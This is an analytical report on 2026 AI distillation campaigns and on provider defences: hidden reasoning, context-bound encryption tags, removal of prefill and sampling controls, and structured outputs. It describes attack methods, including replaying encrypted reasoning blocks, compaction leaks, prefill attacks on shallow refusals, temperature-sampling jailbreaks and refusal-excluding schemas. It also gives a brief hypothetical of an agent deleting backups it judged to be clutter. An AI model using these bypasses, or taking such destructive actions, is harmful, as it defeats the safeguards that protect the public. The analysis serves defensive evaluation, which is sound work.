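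It is harder to say how much of a rival model's ability comes from copying. Toner (2026) told a US Senate committee in April that there is strong evidence that Chinese companies use distillation to extract abilities from American models, but that distillation is far from the only factor in their progress. Sokhansanj (2026) argues in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* that policymakers should settle how much distillation adds to the threat before they lock in new restrictions. That seems fair, because if a company could reach the same level of hacking skill by itself a few months later, hiding reasoning traces would delay it by only those few months.

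One experiment suggests that a stronger teacher model sometimes adds very little. In *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026) trained an open-weight OpenAI model on the outputs of DeepSeek V4 Flash to improve its financial reasoning. The model improved, but a version that learned from its own outputs reached the same score. Financial reasoning may be easier to improve this way than the ability to find security flaws.

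### Does it lose the safeguards?

Training on a model's output cannot copy the safeguards that run on the provider's own servers, such as content filters, account checks and bans.

Refusals, by contrast, come from the model itself, so a student model might learn them. Yu and colleagues tested something similar with a heavily censored teacher, which scored about 45 points higher for censorship on questions sensitive to the Chinese government than on matched control questions. Students trained on its financial reasoning showed no such pattern and stayed at the level of the original American model. The researchers work for a company that sells models built this way, so they have a commercial interest in the result, but it is what one would expect, because financial training examples contain few refusals about politics. Coding examples stolen from a model would likewise contain few refusals about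 weapons.

This result may not hold in other settings. The software vendor Penligent notes that the study found no statistically significant transfer of the teacher's selective behaviour, but that students in other experiments did inherit hidden traits, even from lists of numbers.

A student model can also have its own safeguards. Yu and colleagues' student models kept the habits of the model they started from, and any developer can train a distilled model to refuse. The third premise is therefore a claim about what distillers choose to do. Anthropic words it that way in its October post, saying that companies have *in practice* released such models without safeguards to match their abilities. If the company also publishes the weights, users can remove any refusals it added.

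### Safety or a commercial lead?

Hiding the reasoning also protects a provider's business, and sceptics suspect that providers cite safety because it sounds more respectable than this commercial motive. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* describes distillation as standard industry practice and the use of closed APIs for it as a long-standing grey area. Its author's institute, Ai2, distilled its Olmo models from both open and closed models. The court case between Elon Musk and OpenAI revealed that Musk's company xAI had been distilling from OpenAI. On 9 September, China's Ministry of Commerce also called distillation a widely used and neutral technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*.

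Anthropic is open about its interest in competition. In its February 2026 report, *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, it complained that distillation lets foreign laboratories close the gap that export controls are meant to preserve, and it used the distillation campaigns as an argument for those controls.

The providers reply that they object to particular conduct and its results, not to distillation itself. Anthropic objects to covert campaigns that use networks of fake accounts and produce models close to the best available but with weaker safeguards. OpenAI bases its argument on abilities with both good and bad uses, such as offensive security, and cites its experiment with student models as evidence.

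This makes the safety motive credible but doesn't show that it is the main one. A company worried only about dangerous skills might hide its model's reasoning about computer security and show its reasoning about tax returns, but the providers hide the reasoning on every subject. They could answer that skill at long, difficult problems carries over from one field to another, which is plausible, but a company protecting its lead would also hide the reasoning on every subject.

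Leakage is a bigger problem for safety than for commercial protection. Commercially, it is enough to slow a rival down. For safety, a single open-weight release with the copied ability makes it available to anyone, and a delay helps only if people use the time to prepare. A defence that stops 90% of the copying could therefore be a great commercial success but improve safety only modestly.

### The campaigns and leaks of 2026

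On 23 February, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed the campaigns to them "with high confidence", citing network addresses, data attached to the requests and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Did Anthropic report attempts to obtain reasoning? |
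|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Yes, by having Claude write out reasoning for finished answers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Yes, in a later phase |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No |

By these figures, MiniMax accounted for about four-fifths of the traffic, and Anthropic described MiniMax's targets as coding and tool use. Hiding a model's reasoning does little to stop a distiller who mainly wants examples of finished work. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

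The next large campaign targeted the hidden reasoning. The operators moved encrypted reasoning from one conversation into another, where the model's reply disclosed it. In *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, OpenAI stressed that the operators had not broken the encryption or accessed its stored conversations. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026), OpenAI first noticed a low level of activity on 1 July. On 24 and 25 July it counted 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users. By 28 July, when OpenAI says it fully disrupted the operation, the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000.

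OpenAI said that people working on behalf of Moonshot were behind a "core cluster" of the activity. It published no technical evidence for this, and told CyberScoop that it was withholding further details for security reasons. The July operation was small in volume. CyberScoop reported earlier in the summer that Anthropic had accused another Chinese company, Alibaba, of running 28.8 million interactions with Claude through 25,000 accounts in six weeks.

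Outside researchers told OpenAI about a similar weakness in August. Panfilov and colleagues found that it affected all three large providers. Encrypted blocks were not tied to the conversations they came from, so a caller could replay them elsewhere and recover the text. The recovery was close to complete, with the median recovered trace as long as the original across 120 programming problems for each model. Another researcher had shown in May that callers could move the blocks around, but the team says the providers did not at first consider this a security problem. The providers acted quickly after the second report, and the team says its attacks no longer work.

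After these repairs, Becker (2026) described another leak at OpenAI in *Stealing OpenAI Reasoning Traces via Compaction Smuggling*, published on 26 October. This one came through compaction, the process that condenses the older parts of a long conversation. Becker, who works at the security company Xint, says the flaw had allowed distillation on a large scale. Any feature that handles hidden reasoning could leak it, even one with no obvious connection to secrecy, and providers keep adding features to their agents.

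### Tying a block to its conversation

The main fix was to make each block useless outside the setting that produced it. Encryption alone doesn't do this, because someone can move an encrypted block elsewhere and the same key will still decrypt it. Panfilov and colleagues inferred that providers had been authenticating every block with a single key, so a block from any conversation was valid in any other.

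The remedy is to add a tag that depends on the surroundings. In outline, the provider computes

tag = H(key, reasoning, earlier conversation, model, account)

where H is a function that turns text of any length into a short fingerprint. Changing one letter of the input changes the fingerprint, and nobody without the secret key can compute a valid one. When the block comes back, the provider recalculates the tag from the request it has just received. If the two tags differ, something has changed.

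Anthropic calls its version preserved thinking and explains it on a help page of the same name. When a block is sent back, the API checks that the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the tools and the messages before the block are unchanged. If the online shop updates its instructions halfway through a conversation to mention a delivery strike, the next request fails with an error. The shop can instead choose to have the affected blocks removed, and the model then answers without seeing its earlier reasoning. Anthropic says that by editing the text before a block, a user could otherwise get Claude to decrypt and print the block's contents.

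A separate check ties the block to the account that created it, or to accounts in the same organisation. If a block comes from any other account, the API drops it and continues with the request without returning an error. Anthropic says this makes it harder for distillers to move the blocks they have collected to new accounts after a ban, and protects the private information of people who share transcripts.

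| Claude models | Conversation check on accounts created from 31 August 2026 | Conversation check on older accounts | Account check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.2, Fable 5.2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 | Yes | No | No |

Anthropic began with new accounts because it sees the most distillation there. The exemption for older accounts spares established customers, but it lets a distiller who registered early or can obtain an old account avoid the restriction on four of the six models. Anthropic separately limits the transfer of reasoning from stronger models to weaker ones, because it may be easier to get a weaker model to reveal that reasoning.

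OpenAI ties reasoning to the messages that came before it. If a caller edits one of those messages, O'Shei writes, the API automatically drops the reasoning that followed. Anthropic has an optional setting with the same effect. An error is a nuisance, but the developer can see from it what is wrong. When the API drops reasoning automatically, the software keeps running, and the developer may notice only that the agent has become slower or has started repeating itself.

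OpenAI also scans the arguments of tool calls for leaked reasoning before they reach the caller, since a model might write its hidden reasoning into a field such as the search field of an order lookup. This scan is a content filter rather than an interface restriction like the rule about edited messages.

None of these ties prevents a caller from leaving the conversation unchanged and asking the model how it reached its answer. They also don't help against the method that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek, in which Claude wrote new reasoning to fit an existing answer, so no encrypted block was needed. Providers have to rely on training and filters to stop such requests. The findings of Javaheri and colleagues suggest that reasoning obtained in these ways could still be good enough for another model to learn from.

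### How much did extraction fall?

Both companies report large improvements, which they measured in quite different ways.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | Internal test with simulated attacks | Real distillation campaigns |
| Comparison | GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6.2 Astra | Before and after new defences |
| Measure | Average success rate in extracting protected reasoning | Amount of data that distillers harvested |
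| Result | From 54.0% to 0.2% | About 90 to 99% less |

If every attempt had the same chance of success, an attacker would need about two attempts for each reasoning trace from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and about 500 for each trace from GPT-6.2 Astra. Collecting 800,000 traces, the number of solutions that DeepSeek took from R1, would require about 1.5 million attempts on GPT-6 Astra and about 400 million on GPT-6.2 Astra. The larger figure is 25 times the traffic in the three campaigns that Anthropic exposed in February.

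But both figures are averages, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (日本時事新聞, 2026). An average can hide one method that works well. If a test tried 100 methods equally often, and 99 never worked while the last worked 20% of the time, the average would be 0.2%. A real attacker would use only the method that works, and would succeed 20% of the time. An internal test also covers only the attacks its designers have thought of, and both the July campaign and the October leak exploited something OpenAI had missed.

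Anthropic's figure has the advantage of coming from real attackers. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the number of reasoning tokens distillers extract is now "10 to 100 times lower". The wide range shows that this is a rough estimate, and Anthropic calls the evidence early. The company can count only the extraction it recognises, so Abdullahi's *Anthropic Says New Claude Defenses Cut AI Reasoning Extraction* (2026) describes a drop in *suspected* extraction. The estimate leaves out any distillers who have learned to look like ordinary customers. If others have moved to another company's model, such as Google's Gemini, overall copying has fallen by less than the estimate suggests.

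Neither result shows how much the interface change achieved. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra are different models, and OpenAI describes its defence as a combination of training, safeguards, detection and enforcement. The newer model may be better at refusing to repeat its reasoning. Anthropic introduced preserved thinking alongside improved classifiers (programs that detect and block extraction attempts). It also banned tens of thousands of accounts, according to the Chinese report by 杨 (2026), *Anthropic 推出新防护措施，模型蒸馏攻击窃取数据量最高降低 99%*. The bans alone could account for much of the drop in harvested data.

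OpenAI could separate these effects by repeating its attacks on a single model with one defence switched off at a time. Anthropic could use a natural experiment, because the conversation check on Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 applies only to new accounts. It could compare extraction between new and old accounts before and after the check began. The comparison would be imperfect because distillers favour new accounts, but it would estimate the interface's effect more accurately than either published number does.

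### What it costs developers

Many legitimate programs edit earlier parts of a conversation. Some shorten old messages, which is called compaction, so that a long task still fits into the context window. Others insert reminders or give an agent new tools when it starts a new stage. Anthropic acknowledges that all of these edits can break under preserved thinking, and thinks customers' own compaction code is probably the most common reason they will have to make changes. It offers its own versions of compaction and tool changes instead, both still in beta. Developers who adopt them lower part of their bill, because the API can reuse work it has already done when the conversation is unedited. They also depend more on Anthropic, because software built around one provider's compaction is harder to move to another's.

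Dropping the blocks avoids the errors, but the model may then have to reconstruct its earlier reasoning. Anthropic warns that this can significantly increase the number of output tokens, which the customer pays for, and recommends the setting only as a stopgap.

The filters that accompany the restriction also block some legitimate requests. Anthropic puts the false positive rate below 0.1%, but a business that sends a million requests could still have as many as 1,000 wrongly blocked. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) adds that Anthropic may charge for a blocked request even when the model returns nothing.

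O’Shei's objection is more fundamental. A business that lets an agent work unattended needs to know when it is going wrong, and the reasoning often shows trouble first. Suppose an agent tidying up a database decides that the backup copies are clutter. A readable trace might show that decision several steps before the command to delete them, which leaves time to intervene. If the trace is hidden, the first visible sign may be the command itself. O’Shei concedes that written reasoning isn't always a reliable account of what a model is doing, and a customer can still log every tool call and require approval for the destructive ones. Even so, hiding the reasoning makes the customer less safe, and a provider should weigh that against whatever safety it gains by hindering distillers.

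Encryption also prevents people from seeing everything they share. Programmers often publish records of an agent's work with the encrypted blocks of reasoning still inside. Panfilov and colleagues decoded 315,320 blocks from 6,708 public records and recovered 182 credentials, including 62 API keys and 33 passwords, along with 367 items of personal information. An owner who had removed every secret from the visible text could not see the ones in the blocks to remove them. Providers have since blocked the method the team used, but the team still advises anyone sharing a transcript to delete the encrypted reasoning first.

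## What changes when callers lose control over how a reply is produced?

In 2026, Anthropic withdrew several controls that let callers decide how Claude writes a reply. On its newer models, the API rejects prefill and any change to the sampling settings. On some of them, callers also can't turn off reasoning or force the model to use a tool. The safety case for removing prefill is the strongest, because researchers have measured how much prefill helps an attacker.

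### Why prefill defeats refusals

When a caller prefills the opening of a model's reply, nothing in the text distinguishes that opening from one the model generated. In the writing that models are trained on, people who have just agreed to explain something usually go on to explain it, so a prefilled agreement makes a refusal unlikely.

The probability of a complete harmful answer is the product of two factors:

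P(answer | request) = P(opening | request) × P(rest | request and opening)

Suppose a model without refusal training begins to comply with half of harmful requests and, once it has begun, finishes the harmful answer 90% of the time, so it answers 45% of them overall. Refusal training could reduce how often it begins to comply to one in a thousand without changing how often it then finishes. The model would give the harmful answer about once in 1,100 attempts and would look safe in any ordinary test. But if a caller prefills the reply with a compliant opening, the model would finish the harmful answer 90% of the time.

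Real refusal training works much like this, as Qi, Panda and colleagues found in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024). They tested two small open-weight chat models, Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat and Google's Gemma 7B, and their base versions, which had no safety training, on 330 harmful requests. GPT-4 judged whether each reply was harmful. The Llama chat model began its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time.

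The researchers first used prefill, which means writing the start of a model's reply, to make a model safer. Without prefill, the Llama base model gave harmful replies to 68.6% of the requests. When they started its replies with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%. For Gemma's base model, it fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. Both base models could already continue a refusal, so safety training could make them look safe just by teaching them to produce the first few words.

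To find out where training had changed the models, the team measured the KL divergence between the chat model and the base model at each position of a harmful answer:

D = Σ p(i) log(p(i) / q(i))

Here p(i) is the probability the chat model gives to token i, and q(i) is the probability the base model gives it. D is zero where the two models' probabilities are identical. D was far higher over the first few tokens than later, so deep into a harmful answer the chat model behaved much like the base model.

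The researchers trace this to how companies train models. The example answers that people write for training don't start to comply and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own replies, and once nearly all of those begin with a refusal, it gets almost no training in stopping after it has started to comply.

Supplying the first five tokens of a harmful answer raised the Llama chat model's rate of harmful replies from near zero to 42.1%, and supplying forty raised it to 57.0%. Because the first few tokens cause most of the increase, a provider could not solve the problem by capping the number of tokens callers can prefill.

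### Training a model to stop midway

If refusals fail because training is shallow, deeper training might make removing prefill unnecessary. Qi and colleagues trained the Llama chat model further on 256 harmful requests. In half of this training, the reply began with up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer and then switched to a refusal. They mixed in ordinary requests to keep the model useful.

| Attack on the same kinds of request | Success before | Success after |
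|---|---|---|
| Prefill of 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefill of 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimised suffix | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Varied sampling settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

Retraining made the model's answers only slightly worse. In a standard comparison with an older OpenAI model, judges preferred the retrained model's answers 49.5% of the time, down from 51.8%.

The suffix attack uses a program to optimise text that, when added to a request, makes the model likely to begin its reply by agreeing. Because the model writes this opening itself, removing prefill has no effect on the attack. Deeper training only halved its success rate.

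A later paper, *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), compares a staged form of training with a standard method on three models. Between the 20th and the 100th token of a harmful reply, where the effect of shallow training has usually faded, average suppression of the harmful text rose from 3.3 to 9.0 on the paper's scale. The models also resisted prefill attacks better.

*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) starts from the finding that a model's internal state reflects harm more clearly as a harmful reply goes on, even while the model keeps writing it. This signal is hard to read from the words of the reply, but it becomes clear when the researchers insert the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn partway through the reply. A provider could presumably use this to check a reply midway and stop it, however it began. Such a content filter would let honest developers keep using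 prefill.

Unlike an API rule, deeper training also protects a model whose weights anyone can download. But a success rate of 3% to 5% still lets a patient attacker through, whereas an API that rejects every prefill brings the rate for that attack to zero. A provider worried about even a few dangerous answers has reason to do both.

### Anthropic's removal of prefill

Anthropic used to promote prefilling, which lets callers write the start of Claude's reply. An older Anthropic guide, *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, called this a "unique ability" and recommended it for setting the output format, skipping introductions and keeping Claude in character. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.6 without the feature on 5 February 2026. That model and its successors return an error when a request ends with a partly written reply, though earlier models still accept such requests.

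Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* explains that newer models follow instructions well enough to make most uses of prefill unnecessary. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6, a report on the model's abilities and risks, attributes the removal of prefill to "a change to our API" and adds that prefill was "a significant avenue for misuse in prior models". This identifies a safety benefit, but Anthropic did not give safety as its reason for the change, and the card gives no figures for the misuse.

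Misuse probably still played a part in Anthropic's decision to stop accepting prefill, which is text the caller supplies as the opening of the reply. The other obvious explanation is technical, but it covers only requests that use reasoning, where the reply must begin with the reasoning and has no natural place for the caller's opening. Opus 4.6 reasons only when the caller asks for it, so Anthropic could have kept accepting prefill in all other requests.

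Anthropic counts the restriction on prefill as protection when it scores Opus 4.6. Its automated auditor, a model that probes Claude for bad behaviour, can still use prefill. But Anthropic tells the grading model that whatever Opus 4.6 does after a prefill creates no opportunity for real-world misuse, and so shouldn't count towards many of the scores. Those scores therefore hold only as long as the public can't use prefill.

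The rule covers only the last, unfinished reply. A caller can still invent complete earlier replies in which Claude appears to have helped with something harmful, and then ask it to continue. Anthropic says Opus 4.6 remains vulnerable to this, though less so than other models. Invented replies would be hard to forbid, because customers' software normally resends the whole conversation and may include sample replies for good reasons. On 2 November, Anthropic began offering to keep conversations on its own servers, to speed up long ones. A provider that made this compulsory could reject invented replies, but storing the conversations would raise the same privacy problem as storing reasoning traces.

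For each common use of prefill, Anthropic recommends a replacement:

| What developers used prefill for | What Anthropic recommends |
|---|---|
| Forcing a format or a fixed set of labels | Structured output, or a tool whose argument accepts only the valid labels |
| Skipping an introduction | An instruction to answer directly, and code that removes any introduction left over |
| Getting past needless refusals | A clear request, since newer models refuse more sensibly |
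| Continuing an interrupted reply | Quoting the end of the reply in a user message and asking for the rest |
| Repeating reminders in a long conversation | Putting the reminders in user messages, or supplying them through tools |

Most alternatives to prefilling ask the model to do what callers could previously make it do. A prefilled opening bracket made the model start with the data a program needed, but a model may not follow an instruction to do so. Structured output is the exception because it can enforce the format, though a schema can also fix how a reply starts.

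Honest developers use prefill to get past needless refusals, but the provider can't keep the feature for them alone. If a model refuses a medical app's question about a safe dose, the developer can prefill the first sentence of a willing reply. An attacker does the same thing, and only the subject of the request differs, but an interface restriction applies whatever the subject.

### Sampling settings

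Anthropic withdrew the other controls one at a time, and its release notes don't give a reason for any of them.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Control that the API rejects |
|---|---|---|
| 16 April | Opus 4.7 | Changes to temperature, top-p or top-k |
| 9 June | Fable 5 | Switching reasoning off |
| 1 September | Fable 5.1 | Forced tool use |
| 22 September | Opus 5.5 | Switching reasoning off, forced tool use |

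An old security argument for fixing the sampling settings is that attackers can exploit them. In 2023, Huang and colleagues showed that an attacker could jailbreak open-weight models without changing the request, by varying the temperature and similar settings and sampling replies until one was harmful. When Qi and colleagues repeated the attack on the Llama chat model, it succeeded on 54.9% of their own requests and 84.3% of those in Huang's test set. Deeper refusal training cut the 84.3% to 1.0%.

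The attack works because a higher temperature makes unlikely openings more common. Suppose the logit of a refusal is 6 higher than that of a compliant opening, and no other openings are possible. At temperature 1, about one reply in 400 opens compliantly. At temperature 2, OpenAI's maximum, about one in 21 does. If the temperature were fixed at 1, the attacker would need about 19 times as many requests. The attack would be more expensive, but still possible for anyone who can afford a few thousand requests.

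Anthropic extended the restriction to Opus 4.8 in May and Sonnet 5 in June, and in August it removed the settings from its Python library. Developers who want steadier or more varied answers now have to rely on instructions. Previously, a company that sorts complaints into categories might have set a low temperature so that the same complaint nearly always got the same label, and a company that wanted 20 different slogans might have set a high temperature.

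### Always-on reasoning

"Always on" means the caller can't switch reasoning off, but the model may still answer an easy question directly. Callers can use an effort setting to influence how much the model reasons. Anthropic notes that Fable 5.2 is different because it reasons before almost every reply at high effort and above.

This could help with safety, because a model that first works through a request has a chance to recognise the danger before it writes the opening words that a shallow refusal depends on. But Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, which announces the change to developers, gives neither this reason nor any other. The company also still lets callers switch reasoning off on Haiku 5.5, its model for fast, high-volume work, at all but the highest effort settings, which would be odd if it regarded constant reasoning as an important safeguard.

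Developers who had switched reasoning off to save time and money can now only choose a lower effort level. Their users may also stop seeing the short notes that Opus 5.5 writes between tool calls, because these notes now arrive as part of the model's reasoning and the API omits their text by default. A shop's assistant that used to show customers "Checking your order" would no longer display that message, and the developer would get no error.

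### The end of forced tool use

Normally the model decides whether to call a tool. With forced tool use, the caller could require it to call some tool, or one particular tool. The online shop could make its assistant look up the order before discussing a parcel. Like prefill, this fixes how the reply begins, so the model cannot refuse in words first. Anthropic has not claimed a safety motive for the restriction, though this effect suggests one. None of these sources measures how much forced tool use helped attackers.

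LiteLLM, which makes software that connects applications to many companies' models, offers a technical explanation. Reasoning is always on in Fable 5.1, and a forced call would skip it. This is plausible but incomplete, because Anthropic accepted forced calls on Fable 5, which also reasoned by default with no way to turn it off. Sonnet 5.5 rejects forced calls even though callers can switch off the reasoning at the start of its replies. Anthropic says the restriction also applies to Fable 5.2.

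Callers can still forbid all tools. Anthropic tells those who want a tool used to explain in the prompt when it applies and to turn on a strict mode. Strict mode makes the arguments of any call fit the schema, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will make a call. If the shop's assistant must never guess where a parcel is, the shop now has to check in its own code that the model looked the parcel up, and try again if it didn't.

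### Code that stopped working

The restrictions also broke software that had worked for years. In *Fixing the Claude 4.6 prefilling removal with one import change*, a developer called ProAndMax complained that prefill was removed without a deprecation period, the usual warning time before a feature disappears. Developers with prefills throughout their code had to rewrite a lot of it. ProAndMax published a tool that turns each prefill into an instruction to begin the reply with the same words. This keeps old programs running but no longer guarantees that the reply begins with those words.

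Some programs had been using prefill unintentionally, because the API treats any conversation that ends with an assistant message as a prefill. Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026) describes a fix to its agent-building software, which had failed silently or sent malformed requests in such cases. The fix, released two months after Opus 4.6, adds a user message to the end of the conversation. In a forum post titled *Bug*, a user of Google's coding tool Antigravity reported that Claude had worked for several turns and then crashed with the prefill error, in a session that used 130 credits and produced nothing useful.

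## Do structured outputs restrict the model or give attackers a new control?

Structured output makes a model's reply fit a format that the caller supplies. Whether this makes the model safer depends on who writes the format. If an online shop writes it, customers can get little out of the model except the kind of answer the shop expects. But an attacker can write a format that leaves the model no way to refuse.

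### From schema to permitted tokens

Suppose the shop wants to sort its customers' messages by topic. It writes a schema with one field, "topic", and five permitted values: delivery, refund, fault, account and other. It asks for the reply in JSON, a text format that much web software uses to exchange data.

The API first translates the schema into a grammar, a set of rules that defines every valid reply. Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, quotes OpenAI's Ted Sanders as saying that this translation makes the first request with a new schema slow. Software then follows the reply as the model writes it. At each position it works out which tokens could still lead to a valid reply, gives every other token a probability of zero, and rescales the rest so that they add up to one:

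p′(i) = p(i) / Σ p(j)

Here p(i) is the model's own probability for a permitted token i, and the sum includes only permitted tokens. Suppose the model is about to generate the value of "topic" and there are only four candidate tokens.

| Token | Model's probability | Permitted? | Probability after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorry | 60% | No | 0% |
| The | 25% | No | 0% |
| refund | 10% | Yes | 67% |
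| delivery | 5% | Yes | 33% |

This method, called constrained decoding, has the same effect as a logit bias that bans every forbidden token, with a new list of bans at each step. Rescaling keeps "refund" twice as likely as "delivery", but the final probabilities don't show that the model had put 85% of its probability on tokens that the software removed. If "Sorry" had started at 99.97%, with "refund" at 0.02% and "delivery" at 0.01%, the last column would be the same.

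After "refund", the grammar allows only the punctuation that closes the form, so the software can add it without running the model. *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) measured the time such shortcuts save. On one set of schemas, a model took 6.4 milliseconds per token with Guidance, an open-source library, and 15.4 without constraints.

### How much can five options carry?

A field with k permitted values carries at most log₂ k bits of information, where one bit is enough to answer a yes-or-no question. A choice among the shop's five topics carries at most about 2.3 bits. *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) extends the calculation to whole replies by adding up log₂ of the number of permitted tokens at each step. A step with only one permitted token adds nothing. A free-text field of 100 tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of 100,000, could carry up to about 1,660 bits. Sensible English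 uses only part of that capacity, but still enough to convey a recipe or a customer's address.

A customer who jailbreaks the shop's assistant therefore can't get weapons advice out of the topic field. But the limit applies to each reply separately. A random password of 16 letters and digits contains about 95 bits, so an attacker who could control the model's choice and see the result would need at least 42 replies to extract it. A quota on requests would slow this down.

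If the shop adds even one free-text field, such as "comment", the assistant can write anything in it, which removes most of the protection. OpenAI lets developers require that a string match a pattern, which can limit its length. According to Google Cloud's *Structured outputs with Anthropic Claude models*, schemas for Claude can't include string-length limits, so the shop's own code would have to shorten long comments.

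The number of bits also doesn't measure the consequences of the model's choice. If the shop's software pays out automatically whenever the topic is "refund", a customer needs to cause only one wrong choice to get an undeserved refund. If the model files a report of a smoking charger under "other", the safety team may never see it. A field that approves or rejects a payment carries a single bit, whether the payment is for ten pounds or a million. Counting bits has the same limitation for fixed fields that separate an agent from untrusted text.

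A schema also forces the model to choose when none of the options fits. OpenAI's guide to the feature, *Structured Outputs*, warns that the model may invent values if the input is unrelated to the schema. OpenAI suggests telling the model to return empty values or a fixed sentence in such cases. The shop's "other" option serves the same purpose if the model uses it.

### How reliably does the format hold?

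Geng and colleagues collected nearly 10,000 schemas from real software, ranging from short descriptions of functions to forms with hundreds of fields. They tested six constrained decoding systems on them and recorded whether each system accepted a schema and whether the reply then complied with it.

| Set of schemas | Compliant replies, no constraint | Compliant replies, Guidance | Schemas OpenAI accepted | Compliance of OpenAI's replies to accepted schemas |
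|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function calls | 90% | 96% | 89% | 100% |
| GitHub, easy | 65% | 86% | 30% | 97% |
| GitHub, medium | 38% | 69% | 13% | 92% |
| GitHub, hard | 13% | 41% | 9% | 100% |

The first two columns of results come from a very small open-weight model, so they aren't directly comparable with OpenAI's. OpenAI rejected most of the complex schemas, but its outputs nearly always matched the ones it accepted. Geng and colleagues infer that closed providers support only the features they can enforce reliably. Guidance did best among the open-source systems, although the Guidance project also hosts the benchmark's code.

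A system can be too strict and block valid replies, or too loose and let invalid ones through. Looseness matters more for safety. XGrammar, another open-source library, was too loose at least once in 38 of the 45 categories in an official test suite. A developer who relies on a schema to keep out unwanted text should therefore check each reply again in ordinary code.

A reply that fits its schema can still be wrong. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (2026) reports that constrained decoding in small models removes format errors but leaves well-formed replies with the wrong content. For the same reason, *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) scores the values in a reply as well as its compliance with the schema.

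### Do fixed formats make answers worse?

If structured outputs restrict a model's reasoning, developers who use them for safety will get worse answers. Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) reported in *Let Me Speak Freely?* that strict formats reduced models' ability to reason, and that stricter formats generally reduced it more. But on classification tasks, a fixed format often did as well as free text or better, probably because it ruled out answers outside the allowed set.

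The order of the fields was part of the explanation. On a task that asks for the last letters of several words, GPT-3.5 Turbo put the "answer" field before the "reason" field in every reply it wrote in OpenAI's older JSON mode, so the reasoning came too late to improve the answer.

In *Say What You Mean*, Will Kurt reran the three reasoning tasks on one of the same models and found that structured replies did slightly better. Kurt works at .txt, the company behind the open-source constrained decoding library Outlines, so his employer has a commercial interest in the result. He objected, fairly, that Tam and colleagues had used different prompts for the two conditions, and that one of their JSON prompts mentioned neither JSON nor the required fields. He also criticised their use of a second language model to extract the answers, since a few hand-written rules had recovered more correct answers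 from the same replies.

| Test | Model | Maths problems, free → fixed | Last letters, free → fixed | Shuffled objects, free → fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tam and colleagues | GPT-4o mini | 94.6% → 91.7% | 83.1% → 86.1% | 82.9% → 81.8% |
| Kurt | Llama 3 8B | 77% → 78% | 73% → 77% | 41% → 44% |
| Geng and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, with Guidance | 80.1% → 83.8% | 50.7% → 54.0% | 52.6% → 55.9% |

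The top row comes from a later part of the study by Tam and colleagues, which used OpenAI's schema feature instead of JSON mode and found much smaller losses than their headline finding. Geng and colleagues followed Kurt's prompts, so their result is not fully independent of his. By contrast, Castillo's outside test of Google's Gemini, *The good, the bad, and the ugly of Gemini’s structured outputs*, found a lower score on shuffled objects under a schema (86.2%) than in free text (97.2%).

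*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) separated two ways that requiring a format might worsen a model's output, which earlier tests had mixed together. Asking for the format in the prompt may distract the model, and blocking tokens may lead it to a wrong answer. Geng and colleagues give a hypothetical example of the second, in which a model is about to write "89,000", the software blocks the comma, and the model writes "890000" instead, which is valid but ten times too large.

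Lee and colleagues tested six open-weight models, asking for the same format with and without blocking. The request alone lowered accuracy by an average of 3.9 percentage points, and blocking lowered it by a further 1.6. Most of the loss disappeared when the model could reason freely before giving its answer in the required format.

Lee and colleagues tested four small and mid-priced closed models, and three lost little or no performance when the prompt asked for a format. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast improved slightly when the API also enforced JSON. GPT-5.4 nano also coped with JSON but did badly when the API enforced other formats, and its accuracy on maths fell by 59 points under XML. Flagship models, which the study did not cover, probably do no worse.

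So the early warning was right about some models and set-ups, but fixed formats don't always reduce accuracy. A developer who uses JSON with a recent closed model and lets it reason before it answers should lose little accuracy. OpenAI returns fields in the schema's order, so putting the reasoning field first avoids the problem that Tam and colleagues found.

### When the caller writes the schema

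The shop's schema restricts its customers, but the shop itself can send any schema the API accepts, and so can an attacker with an API account. In the worked example above, the software removed "Sorry" because it didn't fit the schema. An attacker can write a schema that no refusal fits, which reduces the probability of a refusal to zero, however strongly training had favoured one.

Prefill has a similar effect on the opening of a reply, but a schema applies to every token. It can also block the token that ends the reply, so a model that has started a harmful answer can't just stop.

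Researchers found this weakness within hours of OpenAI's launch of structured outputs in 2024, and Cisco then published an early test of it. The test used a public set of requests that models should refuse.

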